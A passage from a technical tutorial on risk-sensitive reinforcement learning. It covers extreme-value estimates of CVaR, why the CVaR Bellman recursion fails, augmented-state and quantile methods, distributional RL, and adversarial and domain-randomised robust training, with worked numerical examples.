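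Importance sampling requires knowing which way to change the conditions, and in a large portfolio of complicated financial contracts, nobody may know which market movements would do the most damage. In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) give this kind of difficulty as a reason to look for an alternative to it.

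### Extrapolating from moderately bad episodes

The alternative comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Let X be the loss in an episode, meaning the return with its sign reversed, and let u be a high threshold. In the 1970s, Pickands, and separately Balkema and de Haan, proved that for a wide class of distributions the amount by which a loss exceeds u follows nearly the same formula once u is high enough:

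P(X − u ≤ y | X > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the generalised Pareto distribution. The scale σ sets the size of the excesses, and the shape ξ sets how quickly large ones become rare. When ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential distribution, 1 − e^(−y/σ). When ξ is positive, very large losses are more common than under an exponential, and the mean is infinite when ξ is at least 1.

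Statisticians call the resulting method peaks over threshold. The trainer picks u, fits ξ and σ to the excesses, and reads off the average loss in the worst fraction α of episodes:

u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], with s = P(X > u)/α,

or u + σ(1 + ln s) when ξ = 0. The ratio s measures how far the estimate reaches beyond the data. For example, s = 100 means that the trainer uses the worst 10% of episodes to estimate the worst 0.1%.

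A simple way to fit the two parameters uses only the mean Ȳ and the variance S² of the excesses:

ξ = (S² − Ȳ²)/(2S²) and σ = Ȳ(S² + Ȳ²)/(2S²).

Take the short path of the maze at α = 0.001. A batch of 400 episodes contains on average 0.4 cases that bad, but it has 40 episodes in its worst 10%. These are the episodes with a loss above u = 12.2. Their excesses have a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 32, so ξ = 0 and σ = 32. The average loss in the worst 0.1% of episodes is then

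12.2 + 32 × (1 + ln 100) ≈ 192.

This is the exact answer, because the guard's payments are exponential. Real tails are rarely so convenient.

With 400 sampled episodes, the parameters are uncertain too. If the trainer knows that ξ is zero and estimates only u and σ, the extrapolated CVaR has a standard error of about 29. The usual CVaR estimate from the same batch is its single worst loss, which averages 149, or 43 too low, and has a standard deviation of about 41. The extrapolation is much more accurate here, though it benefits from using the correct ξ.

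### Extreme-value estimates as a training objective

Davar and colleagues used this estimate to train policies. Their algorithm changes one policy parameter slightly, simulates a new batch with the same random numbers and threshold, and checks how the estimated CVaR changes. It repeats this for every parameter and then updates the policy. To find the threshold, it tries 20 candidates, from the worst 21% of losses to the worst 2%, and tests statistically how well the formula fits the losses above each one. If no candidate fits, the algorithm averages the worst sampled losses instead.

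The first test used losses that followed the generalised Pareto distribution exactly, an ideal case for the extreme-value method because its formula had no error. The policy had one parameter, which controlled the scale of the losses. With 2,000 losses per batch and α = 0.002, the ordinary estimate used only four of them. Over 50 training runs for each of three shape parameters (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), the extreme-value method approached the best policy parameter faster in all three cases, and its advantage grew as the shape parameter increased.

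The second test was more realistic. A bank has sold an option that obliges it to pay the amount by which a share price exceeds 1,000 after 26 weeks. It trades every week to offset this risk, using the share and other options, which are expensive. The policy has one parameter, which is the fraction of the gamma, one component of the risk, that the bank offsets with those other options. Davar and colleagues simulated a million price paths for each of several values of this fraction and found that the best value at α = 0.001 was about 0.60.

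They then trained with each method 100 times. The extreme-value method ended with clearly smaller errors, especially with 1,000 paths per batch, where the ordinary estimate relies on a single path. Neither method settled at exactly 0.60, because both estimates are biased in finite samples.

The algorithm is practical only for policies with very few parameters, since each parameter needs its own batch. Somayaji, Wang and colleagues used a different method to train neural networks in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025). Their agent learns a distribution of future returns for each state and action, and replaces the worst 4% with a fitted Pareto tail. It then favours actions with better predicted tails.

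They tested it on simulated walking and running robots. In one task, a running robot had a 5% chance of a penalty of 50 at each step over a speed limit. Their agents exceeded the limit on 2.9% of steps, while three other risk-averse methods averaged between 17% and 41%. Their agents earned about the same reward as the best competitor. In a similar task with a two-legged walker, their agents also exceeded the limit least often, but earned a reward of 173, while one competitor earned 588.

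These penalties are less rare than they sound. A robot that speeds for 100 steps has a 0.6% chance of avoiding a penalty, so every method encountered many of them in training. The tests show that the agents avoid a random hazard, but they are weak evidence about events that occur once in thousands of episodes. When Somayaji and colleagues replaced the occasional large penalty with a small random one at every step over the limit, their agents still broke the limit least often, but their CVaR was 116, compared with 210 for the best competitor, because obeying the limit now reduced returns more than breaking it did.

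*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme value theory to constraints. It keeps costs separate from rewards and uses extreme samples to control the tail of the costs, whereas most constrained methods limit only the average cost.

### The hedging test of October 2026

Pérez Mendoza and Godin removed the main limitation of the 2024 algorithm. They write the extreme-value estimate as a formula that software can differentiate, so one calculation gives the gradient for every parameter. Their hedging network has roughly 10,000 parameters, and the older algorithm would have needed about 10,000 extra batches for each update. Their method keeps the threshold fixed while computing the gradient and uses the ordinary estimate if no threshold fits.

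It does require losses that change smoothly with the policy's parameters. A hedge meets this requirement because its gain or loss is the position held times the change in price, but a maze in which the agent moves one square left or right does not.

In the test, a share starts at 100 and the option pays out only if the price is above 140 after 63 trading days. About one path in 40 contains a sudden jump, typically a rise of around 50%. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained one network on the ordinary CVaR estimate and another on the extreme-value estimate, both at α = 0.001, with everything else the same. They tested both on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 extreme paths, chosen because their option payouts were in the top 0.1%. The table gives the hedging errors, with losses shown as positive numbers.

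| | Ordinary estimate | Extreme-value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths: mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths: 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary paths: largest | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| Extreme paths: mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths: 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths: largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The two networks perform almost identically on ordinary paths, but on extreme paths the second loses 43% less on average. That difference, 7.46 on one path in a thousand, changes the overall mean by less than 0.01.

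The 43% reduction was measured on extreme paths that Pérez Mendoza and Godin chose by the option's payout, and these need not be the paths on which each network loses the most. The result therefore doesn't show that the new objective cuts tail risk by 43%, and they warn against reading it as an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison of four training runs per method, the extreme-value objective lowered the CVaR, which both methods were meant to minimise, faster and more steadily at first. After about 20 of the 50 passes through the data, the two methods had nearly the same CVaR.

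The cause of the gap is also uncertain. If the ordinary estimate did worse because it had too few extreme losses to learn from, more data should have helped. Pérez Mendoza and Godin repeated the training with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 paths. The extreme-value network did better on the extreme paths every time, but neither method improved steadily with more data. The advantage looks repeatable in this market model, but a shortage of extreme losses may not be its only cause.

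### When the extrapolation misleads

The threshold u must be low enough to leave sufficient excesses to fit, but high enough to exclude ordinary losses, which carry little information about the tail. In the running-robot task, when Somayaji and colleagues fitted the Pareto tail to the worst 10% of the distribution instead of the worst 4%, the share of steps over the speed limit rose from 2.9% to 35%. The reported CVaR still improved, from 157 to 184. They define this CVaR by the agent's own learned distribution, so the improvement may only mean that a badly fitted tail made the agent's estimates too optimistic.

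An error in the shape has a larger effect the further we extrapolate. Suppose the shape is different but the worst 10% of episodes in the maze still exceed the threshold by 32 on average. The estimated loss in the worst 0.1% is then as follows.

| Shape ξ | Estimated loss at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 140 |
| 0 | 192 |
| 0.2 | 286 |
| 0.4 | 469 |

With 40 excesses, the standard error of the fitted shape is about 0.16, so one batch is hardly enough to distinguish the first three rows. The simple formula for ξ also always gives a result below one half, so it understates the heaviest tails. A goodness-of-fit test gives limited protection because it often fails to reject a wrong shape when there are few excesses.

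The tail can also change beyond the range of the data. If the guard could never take more than 100, no short-path episode would lose more than 90. The simple formulas, applied to the worst 10% of episodes, would still give an average loss of about 123 in the worst 0.1%. An agent trained on that figure would be too cautious, which may be acceptable.

The opposite mistake, underestimating the loss, is worse. If the guarded path also has the trapdoor, one episode in a thousand loses another 10,000, and the average loss in the worst 0.1% of episodes rises to about 10,000. But in two batches out of three the trapdoor never opens, and the estimate stays around 192. No choice of threshold would help, because the guard's payments contain no information about the trapdoor. A trainer who knows about the trapdoor can open it more often in the simulator and correct for this with importance weights, but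 neither method will reveal a trapdoor nobody thought to simulate.

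## Learning a value function for the tail

Most of the training methods so far score whole episodes. With a value function, an agent can learn from single steps, because it can judge an action by the state that follows without waiting for the episode to end. For the mean return, the value function satisfies the Bellman equation,

v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) },

where r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. The agent can therefore find the best action in each state separately, working backwards from the end. This doesn't work for static CVaR, which is the CVaR of the whole episode's return.

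### Why the recursion fails

This problem does not arise in the simplified maze because its agent makes only one choice. A two-step episode with α = 0.75 illustrates it. The agent first receives 0 or 10 with equal probability. It then chooses between a certain 1 and a gamble that gives 6 or −2 at even odds. Each of the four possible plans has four equally likely returns, so its CVaR is the average of the lowest three.

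| After 0 | After 10 | Returns | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 1, 1, 11, 11 | 4.33 |
| gamble | gamble | −2, 6, 8, 16 | 4 |
| gamble | safe | −2, 6, 11, 11 | 5 |
| safe | gamble | 1, 1, 8, 16 | 3.33 |

The best plan gambles after 0 and plays safe after 10. After 0, both results of the gamble fall in the worst three-quarters of returns, so only their mean matters, and the gamble's mean of 2 is better than the safe option's 1. After 10, a loss would lower the return to 8, which counts in full, but a win would raise it to 16, which is outside the tail and therefore ignored.

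Now suppose the agent reapplies CVaR to the remaining return at the second step. The gamble scores (0.5 × (−2) + 0.25 × 6)/0.75 = 0.67 and the safe choice scores 1, so the agent always plays safe. Switching from the gamble to the safe choice after 0 raises the CVaR of the remaining return from 0.67 to 1 but lowers the CVaR of the whole return from 5 to 4.33. This cannot happen with the mean, because raising the mean return after one outcome always raises the mean of the whole return.

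The best policy also needs memory. The agent has the same two options after 0 and after 10, so a policy based only on the available options must choose the same way in both cases. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the CVaR of a random mixture of two plans is never higher than that of the better plan. Without memory, the agent can get at most 4.33.

Even an agent with memory may abandon its plan if it reassesses the risk partway through an episode, a problem called time inconsistency. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with α = 0.1. The agent receives 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise it must choose between a certain 0 and a bet that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, the episodes that reach this choice are exactly the worst 10%, so planning to take the bet gives a CVaR of 0.7 and planning to refuse it gives 0.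 But once the agent reaches the choice, the worst 10% of the bet's outcomes are −2, so it takes the certain 0.

### Carrying the reward collected so far

Bäuerle and Ott (2011) restored the Bellman equation by giving the agent one extra number to remember. They started from the earlier formula, in which the CVaR is the highest value of y − E[(y − G)⁺]/α over all targets y. For a fixed y, the best policy is the one with the smallest expected shortfall below y, which is an ordinary average. To minimise it, the agent needs to know how far it still is from the target. It carries a number b that starts at y and falls by the amount of each reward, and it chooses its actions from the augmented state (s, b). Without discounting, the smallest expected shortfall W satisfies

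W(s, b) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′, b − r(s, a)),

and at the end of the episode W equals b if b is positive and 0 otherwise.

In the two-step example with a target of 11, an agent that has received 0 needs 11 more. The certain 1 would leave a shortfall of 10, and the gamble would leave 5 or 13, which average 9, so the agent gambles. An agent that has received 10 needs only 1 more. The certain 1 would leave no shortfall, and the gamble would leave 1.5 on average, so the agent takes the certain 1. The expected shortfall across both cases is 4.5, so the score is 11 − 4.5/0.75 = 5.

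The agent must also find the best target. The last three columns of the table give the score for three tail levels.

| Target y | After 0 | After 10 | Expected shortfall | α = 0.25 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | either | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | gamble | either | 2 | −2 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 11 | gamble | safe | 4.5 | −7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 16 | gamble | gamble | 9 | −20 | 4 | 7 |

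The highest number in each of these columns is the best possible CVaR at that level. The shortfalls don't depend on α, so the agent can calculate them once and reuse them for every tail level. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same kind of augmented state for agents that learn their rewards from people's judgements.

One drawback of this method is that even a small environment has infinitely many augmented states, because b can be any number. Another is that the agent receives no signal until the episode ends, when it learns its shortfall. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out a third problem in environments with discounting and no fixed end. The equation then contains no rewards, so each update multiplies the estimates by γ, and any bounded starting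 guess shrinks to zero.

In February 2026, Muni and colleagues proposed rewarding the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall. The adjusted reward is b⁺ − (b − r)⁺, where b is the remaining target, r is the original reward for that step, and x⁺ is x if positive and 0 otherwise. For example, if the agent is 1 short of its target and receives 6, its adjusted reward is 1, but if it loses 2, its adjusted reward is −2. Without discounting, these are the adjusted rewards of Return Capping with the cap set at y. With discounting, Muni and colleagues divide the remaining target by γ after each step, so the rewards add up correctly, unlike those of Return Capping.

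Muni and colleagues tested the idea on a robot that crosses a grid to a goal, losing 1 for each step and 10 for each crater it enters. The robot sometimes moves in an unintended direction. They used 5,000 values of b and ran two algorithms ten times each: value iteration, which uses known transition probabilities, and Q-learning, which learns from experience. A single observed step can update the estimates for all 5,000 values, because the agent can calculate how each would have changed.

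At low α, the robot took a longer, safer route under both algorithms, so it entered fewer craters and had a better CVaR than under the risk-neutral policy. The two algorithms' results agreed closely except at α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the preferred route changes.

The proof bounds the error from using a grid for b, but the bound is loose. If the agent loses up to 1 per step, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05, returns lie between −100 and 0. A grid of 5,000 values then guarantees only that the CVaR is within about 79 of the best. In the experiments, the error shrank as the grid became finer. So far the method has been tried only with tables of values, not with neural networks.

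### Carrying a running risk level

Chow and colleagues (2015) had the agent carry a risk level instead of a remaining target. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to cover with a grid. They started from a formula that splits the CVaR of a fixed policy by the next state:

CVaR_α(G) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(G | s′).

The factors ξ(s′) lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1, as in the dual form of CVaR. After a move to s′, the risk level changes from α to αξ(s′).

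For the best plan in the two-step example, ξ is 4/3 after a first reward of 0 and 2/3 after a first reward of 10. After 0, the risk level rises from 0.75 to 1, so the agent compares means and gambles. After 10, the risk level falls to 0.5, so the agent compares 1 for the safe option with −2 for the gamble and plays safe. The formula gives ½ × 4/3 × 2 + ½ × 2/3 × 11 = 5, which is correct.

To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues let the agent choose the best action separately for each state and risk level. Researchers generally accepted that this would find the best CVaR if the grid of risk levels was fine enough, and several later methods relied on this claim. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refuted it with a counterexample.

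In the counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent enters one of two equally likely states. In one, it receives 10. In the other, it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. Choosing the certain 0 gives an overall CVaR of 0 and choosing the gamble gives −14, so the best CVaR is 0, but the recursion computes 4.

We can explain the error by treating the reweighting as an opponent who changes the probability of reaching the choice. In the true CVaR, the agent commits to an action and the opponent then picks the worst probability for it. In the recursion, the opponent moves first, because it sets the risk level on which the agent's action depends. If the opponent made reaching the choice certain, the level would be 1 and the agent would gamble for a mean of 40. The opponent therefore does best to stop at a probability of 0.6, which gives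 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. At the resulting level of 0.6, both actions have a CVaR of 0, so the recursion does not distinguish the right action from the one that gives −14, even on a finer grid.

The formula is still correct for evaluating a policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level. Godbout and Durand explained why it fails for policies whose actions do. They proved that the recursion can overestimate such a policy's CVaR but never underestimates it. In the counterexample, the worst case for the certain 0 puts all the weight on the choice, which raises the risk level there to 1. But the policy gambles at level 1, so the recursion never evaluates the certain 0 under that weighting. A search for the policy with the highest value can therefore pick one whose value is overestimated.

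Similar reasoning led to their result that there may be no single policy of this kind that is optimal at every starting level. In a version with three actions, agents that start with α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a running level of 0.5, yet each should take a different action there. Tracking the remaining target avoids this conflict, because two agents with the same state and b face the same problem whatever their α.

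### Applying CVaR again at every step

A designer can also change the objective so that later choices never contradict the plan. Dynamic CVaR replaces the average in the Bellman equation with a CVaR:

v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ CVaR_α(v(S′)) },

where S′ is the random next state. The agent needs no extra memory and has no reason to change its mind. In the two-step example it always plays safe, and its static CVaR is 4.33 instead of 5.

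The main drawback is that caution builds up over the steps. In another example from Gagne and Dayan, a loss of 5 occurs only if four events happen in a row, each with probability 0.1. With α = 0.1, the CVaR at each step depends only on the bad branch, so the loss is still valued at 5 at the start. The agent therefore accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5. The resulting score is also hard to interpret because it is not the mean return over any fixed fraction of episodes.

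Gagne and Dayan compared three kinds of agent in a grid above a lava pit, with α = 0.18. The reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling into the pit. An agent may slip downwards on any move, and does so twice as often when moving right as when moving left.

- The agent with dynamic CVaR gave up at once and left on the left.
- The agent with static CVaR headed right from every row, even the one just above the lava.
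- The agent that reapplied CVaR to the remaining return set off to the right but turned back after slipping.

The static policy came from the method of Chow and colleagues, so it may not be exactly optimal, but its behaviour in the bottom row is typical of static CVaR. An agent that started in that row would have exited on the left. An agent that has slipped into it is already in one of the worst episodes, so it weighs the remaining outcomes more like a risk-neutral agent. That improves the tail measured over whole episodes, but a designer may not want a car to take more risks after a skid.

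For a system that runs continuously, the tail of the cost in a single period may matter more than the tail of the total cost. In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) minimise the CVaR of the cost per step in steady state. This objective has its own Bellman equation, but the equation only identifies locally optimal policies. The objective is also the same whether ten high-cost periods occur in a row or are scattered.

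### Objectives that do split into steps

Without discounting, an agent optimising the entropic risk measure does not need to remember past rewards. The measure uses the average of e^(−βG), and rewards already collected multiply this average by the same factor whatever the agent does next, so they cannot affect its choice.

VaR does need memory, but its running risk level works where that of CVaR fails. To get an α-quantile of at least x, the agent must keep the probability of a return below x to at most α. This probability is a sum over the possible next states, and the agent can minimise each part separately. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, turned this into a Bellman equation:

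q(s, α, a) = VaR_α[ r(s, a) + γ max over a′ of q(S′, U, a′) ],

where U is a random level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of S′. In words, draw a next state and a level, find the best quantile available there at that level, add the reward, and take the α-quantile of the results.

In the two-step example, the best quantile at the second step is 1 for levels below one half and 6 for levels above it. Adding the first reward gives 1, 6, 11 and 16, each with probability one quarter. The best VaR is therefore 1 at α = 0.2, 6 at α = 0.3, 11 at α = 0.6 and 16 at α = 0.8, and checking the four plans confirms these values.

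CVaR differs because it averages the quantiles below α, and no single plan achieves all four values. At α = 0.75, the best values of those quantiles average (1 + 6 + 11)/3 = 6, but the best plan has a CVaR of only 5.

The equation also lets an agent learn without knowing the transition probabilities. After every observed step, quantile Q-learning moves each estimate slightly up or down, by amounts chosen so that it settles at the α-quantile. Because α is continuous, the agent uses a grid of levels and calculates upper and lower limits on the true value. Hau and colleagues proved that the method converges, and in small environments it performed better than earlier algorithms. It still optimises VaR, which doesn't measure how bad the worst episodes are.

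### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of the remaining return for each state and action. Let Z(s, a) be that random return. Then

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γ Z(S′, A′),

where R is the reward and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. Some programs store the probabilities of a fixed set of returns, and others store a fixed number of quantiles. After each step, the program takes the distribution stored for the next state and action, multiplies its returns by γ and adds the reward. It then moves the estimate for the current state and action towards the result.

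Lim and Malik (2022) showed that using these distributions to choose the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR in general optimises neither static nor dynamic CVaR. This is the rule that gave 4.33 in the two-step example, where the agent knew the distributions exactly. The rule ignores the rewards collected so far, which an agent needs to take into account to optimise static CVaR. It also uses the full distribution of returns, whereas dynamic CVaR uses only the values of the next states at each step.

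The usual correction is to add the remaining target to the state. Moghimi and Ku extended this to spectral risk measures, which can combine several CVaRs and so need several targets. Their agent estimates the distribution of returns from the start of the episode and takes the targets from that distribution's quantiles. It then learns the best policy for those targets and repeats both steps. To use the targets, the agent also tracks the reward so far and the accumulated discount.

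In theory the score never falls from one round to the next, but the process can stop short of the best policy. In the two-step example with α = 0.76, an agent that always gambles has a VaR of 16, and always gambling is also the best policy for a target of 16. The agent therefore stays at a CVaR of 4.16, although the best possible CVaR is 5.08. Trying every possible target would solve this for CVaR, but Moghimi and Ku consider it impractical for spectral measures in general.

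They compared their method with the simpler rule of reapplying CVaR at every step, which is wrong in theory. In a trading task with α = 0.5, their agents had a CVaR of 0.27, against 0.14 for agents using the simpler rule. At α = 0.2, the simpler rule had a slightly higher CVaR (−0.17 against −0.21) but a lower mean return (0.40 against 0.56).

In a windy version of Lunar Lander, Moghimi and Ku's agents trained for CVaR at α = 0.2 scored −13.5 on that measure. Agents trained by the same method for the mean scored −8.1, and those trained for an equal mixture of the two scored −2.9. Moghimi and Ku suggest that blindness to success is one reason training for the tail alone did worse. The ranking is uncertain because scores varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 21.

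A learned distribution can also help a policy gradient method. In *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024) use it to calculate the gradient of the static CVaR. They prove that training approaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. In a simulated walk along a cliff, their method found the best policy with far fewer samples than a method that estimated the gradient from whole episodes. But its policies depend only on the current state, so in the two-step example they could not do better than 4.33.

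### Exploring with a cautious objective

An agent that judges actions by their worst outcomes may stop trying a good action after a few bad outcomes and never learn its true value. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, counter this by raising the estimated returns of rarely tried actions. For an action tried n times, their method moves c/√n of the probability from the worst returns to the highest possible return, where the constant c sets the strength of the optimism. The idea comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which also gives the confidence band for a percentile plot.

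With c = 1, an agent that has taken the short path of the maze 16 times ignores the worst 25% of the returns it has seen. Those returns would normally include every meeting with the guard, so the path still looks attractive. After 10,000 tries, the agent ignores only the worst 1%, and the guard's penalties dominate the estimated tail.

Keramati and colleagues tested the method with α = 0.25 on three simulated problems: when to replace a machine, how to treat HIV and how much insulin to give people with type 1 diabetes. It learned good policies faster than methods that explored by taking random actions. For diabetes, they tuned the settings on one simulated adult and tested them on three others. In those three, the share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar fell from 11.2% to 4.2%, from 2.3% to 1.4% and from 3.3% to 1.7%.

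Keramati and colleagues proved that the estimates are optimistic when the agent evaluates a fixed policy in a small environment, but not that the agent finds the best policy. The agent chooses actions by the CVaR of the remaining return, and they acknowledge that a policy without memory can be suboptimal. The method reduces harm only by shortening the learning period, since the agent still has to try dangerous actions to learn that they are dangerous. Keramati and colleagues recommend it for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

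## Training against an adversary

The methods described so far aim for good results under the probabilities of the training environment. Those probabilities may be wrong, and an agent can prepare for that by training against an adversary that makes conditions worse within set limits. The adversary may push on a robot, change how likely each outcome is, or briefly take over the controls. In most versions, the agent maximises its mean return and the adversary minimises it:

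max over π of min over p in 𝒫 of J(π, p).

Here J(π, p) is the mean return of policy π under transition probabilities p, and the uncertainty set 𝒫 contains the transition probabilities the adversary may choose. A Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment, has fixed transition probabilities. Replacing them with an uncertainty set gives a robust Markov decision process.

Suppose the designer of the simplified maze knows only that the guard is present in between 10% and 30% of episodes. The adversary picks 30%, which makes the short path worth 16 − 6 − 0.3 × 32 = 0.4, so the agent takes the long path. If the upper limit were 24%, the short path would be worth 2.3. The agent would take it, even though its worst 5% of episodes would average −72, because the agent still judges each path by its mean return under the odds the adversary picks.

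### Finding the worst case one state at a time

In an environment with many steps, this problem is intractable in general, but it becomes manageable if the uncertainty set is rectangular. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) distinguishes two versions. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state, and in an sa-rectangular set, separately for each pair of state and action. A choice in one place never limits the choices elsewhere, so in the sa-rectangular case the Bellman equation needs only an extra minimum:

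v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′) }.

The paper proves that, in general, solving such an equation gives the right answer only for these kinds of set. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls the problem "very unwieldy" without rectangularity. When the set is rectangular, a policy based only on the current state can be optimal, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains, so the agent doesn't need the extra memory that static CVaR requires.

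The drawback of a rectangular adversary is extra pessimism. Suppose a route has two gates and one guard, who is at one gate or the other in 40% of episodes. The designer doesn't know the exact split, but knows that the guard is at each gate in between 10% and 30% of episodes. If meeting the guard lowers the return by 32 on average, the expected loss is 0.4 × 32 = 12.8 however the guard divides the time. A rectangular adversary ignores the 40% total and puts the guard at each gate in 30% of episodes, which raises the expected loss to 0.6 × 32 = 19.2.

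Real errors are often linked across steps. A robot that is heavier than expected is heavier at every step, but a rectangular adversary could make it heavy when it jumps and light when it needs grip. The opponent in the dual form of static CVaR has one budget for the whole episode and must choose where to use it.

### Agent and adversary take turns

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the calculation of the worst case with a second neural network that learns to cause trouble. Training alternates between the two networks:

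1. Hold the adversary fixed. Run a batch of episodes in which both act at every step, update the agent by policy gradient, and repeat a set number of times.
2. Hold the agent fixed. Run new batches and update the adversary in the same way, using the agent's rewards with the sign reversed.
3. Go back to step 1.

The agent and the adversary may never settle on fixed strategies. In a maze with two equally short paths, where the adversary could guard only one, the agent would learn to use the other. The adversary would then move the guard there, and the agent would switch back. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, list such oscillation among the usual faults of adversarial training.

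In small environments, an agent can calculate the adversary's best move instead of training against a learned adversary. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) considers an adversary that, with a fixed probability, can send the agent to any state. The adversary's best move is always to send it to the state with the lowest value, so the agent can use that value directly in its updates. In the paper's experiments, this method varied less during training than the alternating method.

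Pinto and colleagues tested their method on five simulated robots. The adversary pushed on chosen points, such as the feet of a walking robot, and a limit on its force took the place of α. They argue that a stronger adversary makes the agent train on lower percentiles, but they give no formula relating the two. Very large forces made training unstable, and a strong enough adversary could always stop the agent from doing its task.

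The adversary's attacks made sense. When the agent was balancing a pole on a stationary cart, the adversary pushed the pole further in the direction it was already leaning. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the same direction as the cart, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task. Without any disturbance, adversarial training gave a higher mean return over the 50 than ordinary training on four robots and about the same on the fifth. The two methods' best policies differed less. Adversarial training raised the best return from 5,093 to 5,444 on a running robot and from 5,418 to 5,854 on a walking one, but lowered it slightly on a swimming robot (358 to 354) and a hopping one (3,614 to 3,590). Its policies were also more robust to changes in mass and friction. The paper's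 percentile plots rank training runs by average return, so they show that fewer runs turned out badly, but not how a policy performs in its worst episodes.

### A cautious driver and a reckless one

Pan and colleagues added risk aversion to adversarial training in 2019. Their agent drives a simulated car around a racetrack, and the adversary takes one action after every ten of the agent's. Each uses a network with ten outputs, trained on different samples of the data, to make ten estimates of each action's value. The agent subtracts 0.1 times the variance of the ten estimates from the value of each action, and the adversary adds the same amount to its own. As a result, the agent avoids actions on which the estimates disagree, while the adversary favours them.

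When the adversary took part from the start, the agent never earned any reward, so Pan and colleagues trained the agent alone for the first 550,000 steps. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), which deals with attacks on the agent's observations, also tests increasing the adversary's influence gradually.

The table gives the average best score per episode for damage or getting stuck, where 0 means that neither happened. Each occurrence carries a penalty of 2.5.

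| Training | Normal driving | Random disturbances | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value estimate | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten estimates | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ten, random disturbances | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ten, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ten, random disturbances, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten, adversary, risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The full method did best in every column, but random disturbances produced almost all of the improvement in normal driving. The adversary made a large difference only in the tests with disturbances, especially when another adversary was controlling the car. Pan and colleagues explain that a crash takes many deliberate steps in one direction, which random disturbances rarely produce.

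The variance in this method measures how much the ten estimates of the mean return disagree, not how much the returns themselves vary. The estimates move closer together as data accumulate. In the maze, they would all end up at 3.6 for the short path, the risk term would disappear, and the agent would walk past the guard. While data are scarce, a rare large loss does make the estimates disagree, because it appears in some of the ten samples and not in others. The risk term therefore protects mainly against uncertainty about the mean, and only indirectly against rare large losses.

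### Many simulators instead of an opponent

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained agents to cope with modelling errors without using a second learner. Their algorithm draws a batch of simulators with different physical properties, such as mass and friction, and runs one episode in each. It then updates the policy using only the worst fraction α of those episodes. Starting with a small α made training unstable, so they began with α = 1.

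A one-legged hopping robot was trained with α = 0.1 and torso masses drawn from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5. Robots trained on a single mass fell over when the mass changed even slightly. The robot trained on many masses hopped well at almost every mass tested, with almost no loss of performance.

The stated objective is the average of the mean returns in the worst simulators, but the algorithm ranks single episodes. A low return can therefore come from a difficult simulator or from bad luck in an easy one. This matters in the maze, but less for the hopper, where chance plays a small part. Suppose half the maze simulators have a guard in 10% of episodes and half in 30%. The short path's mean return in the worse half is 0.4, but the worst 5% of single episodes average −66.4, the same as if every simulator had a guard in 20% of episodes.

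### Limiting the adversary by divergence

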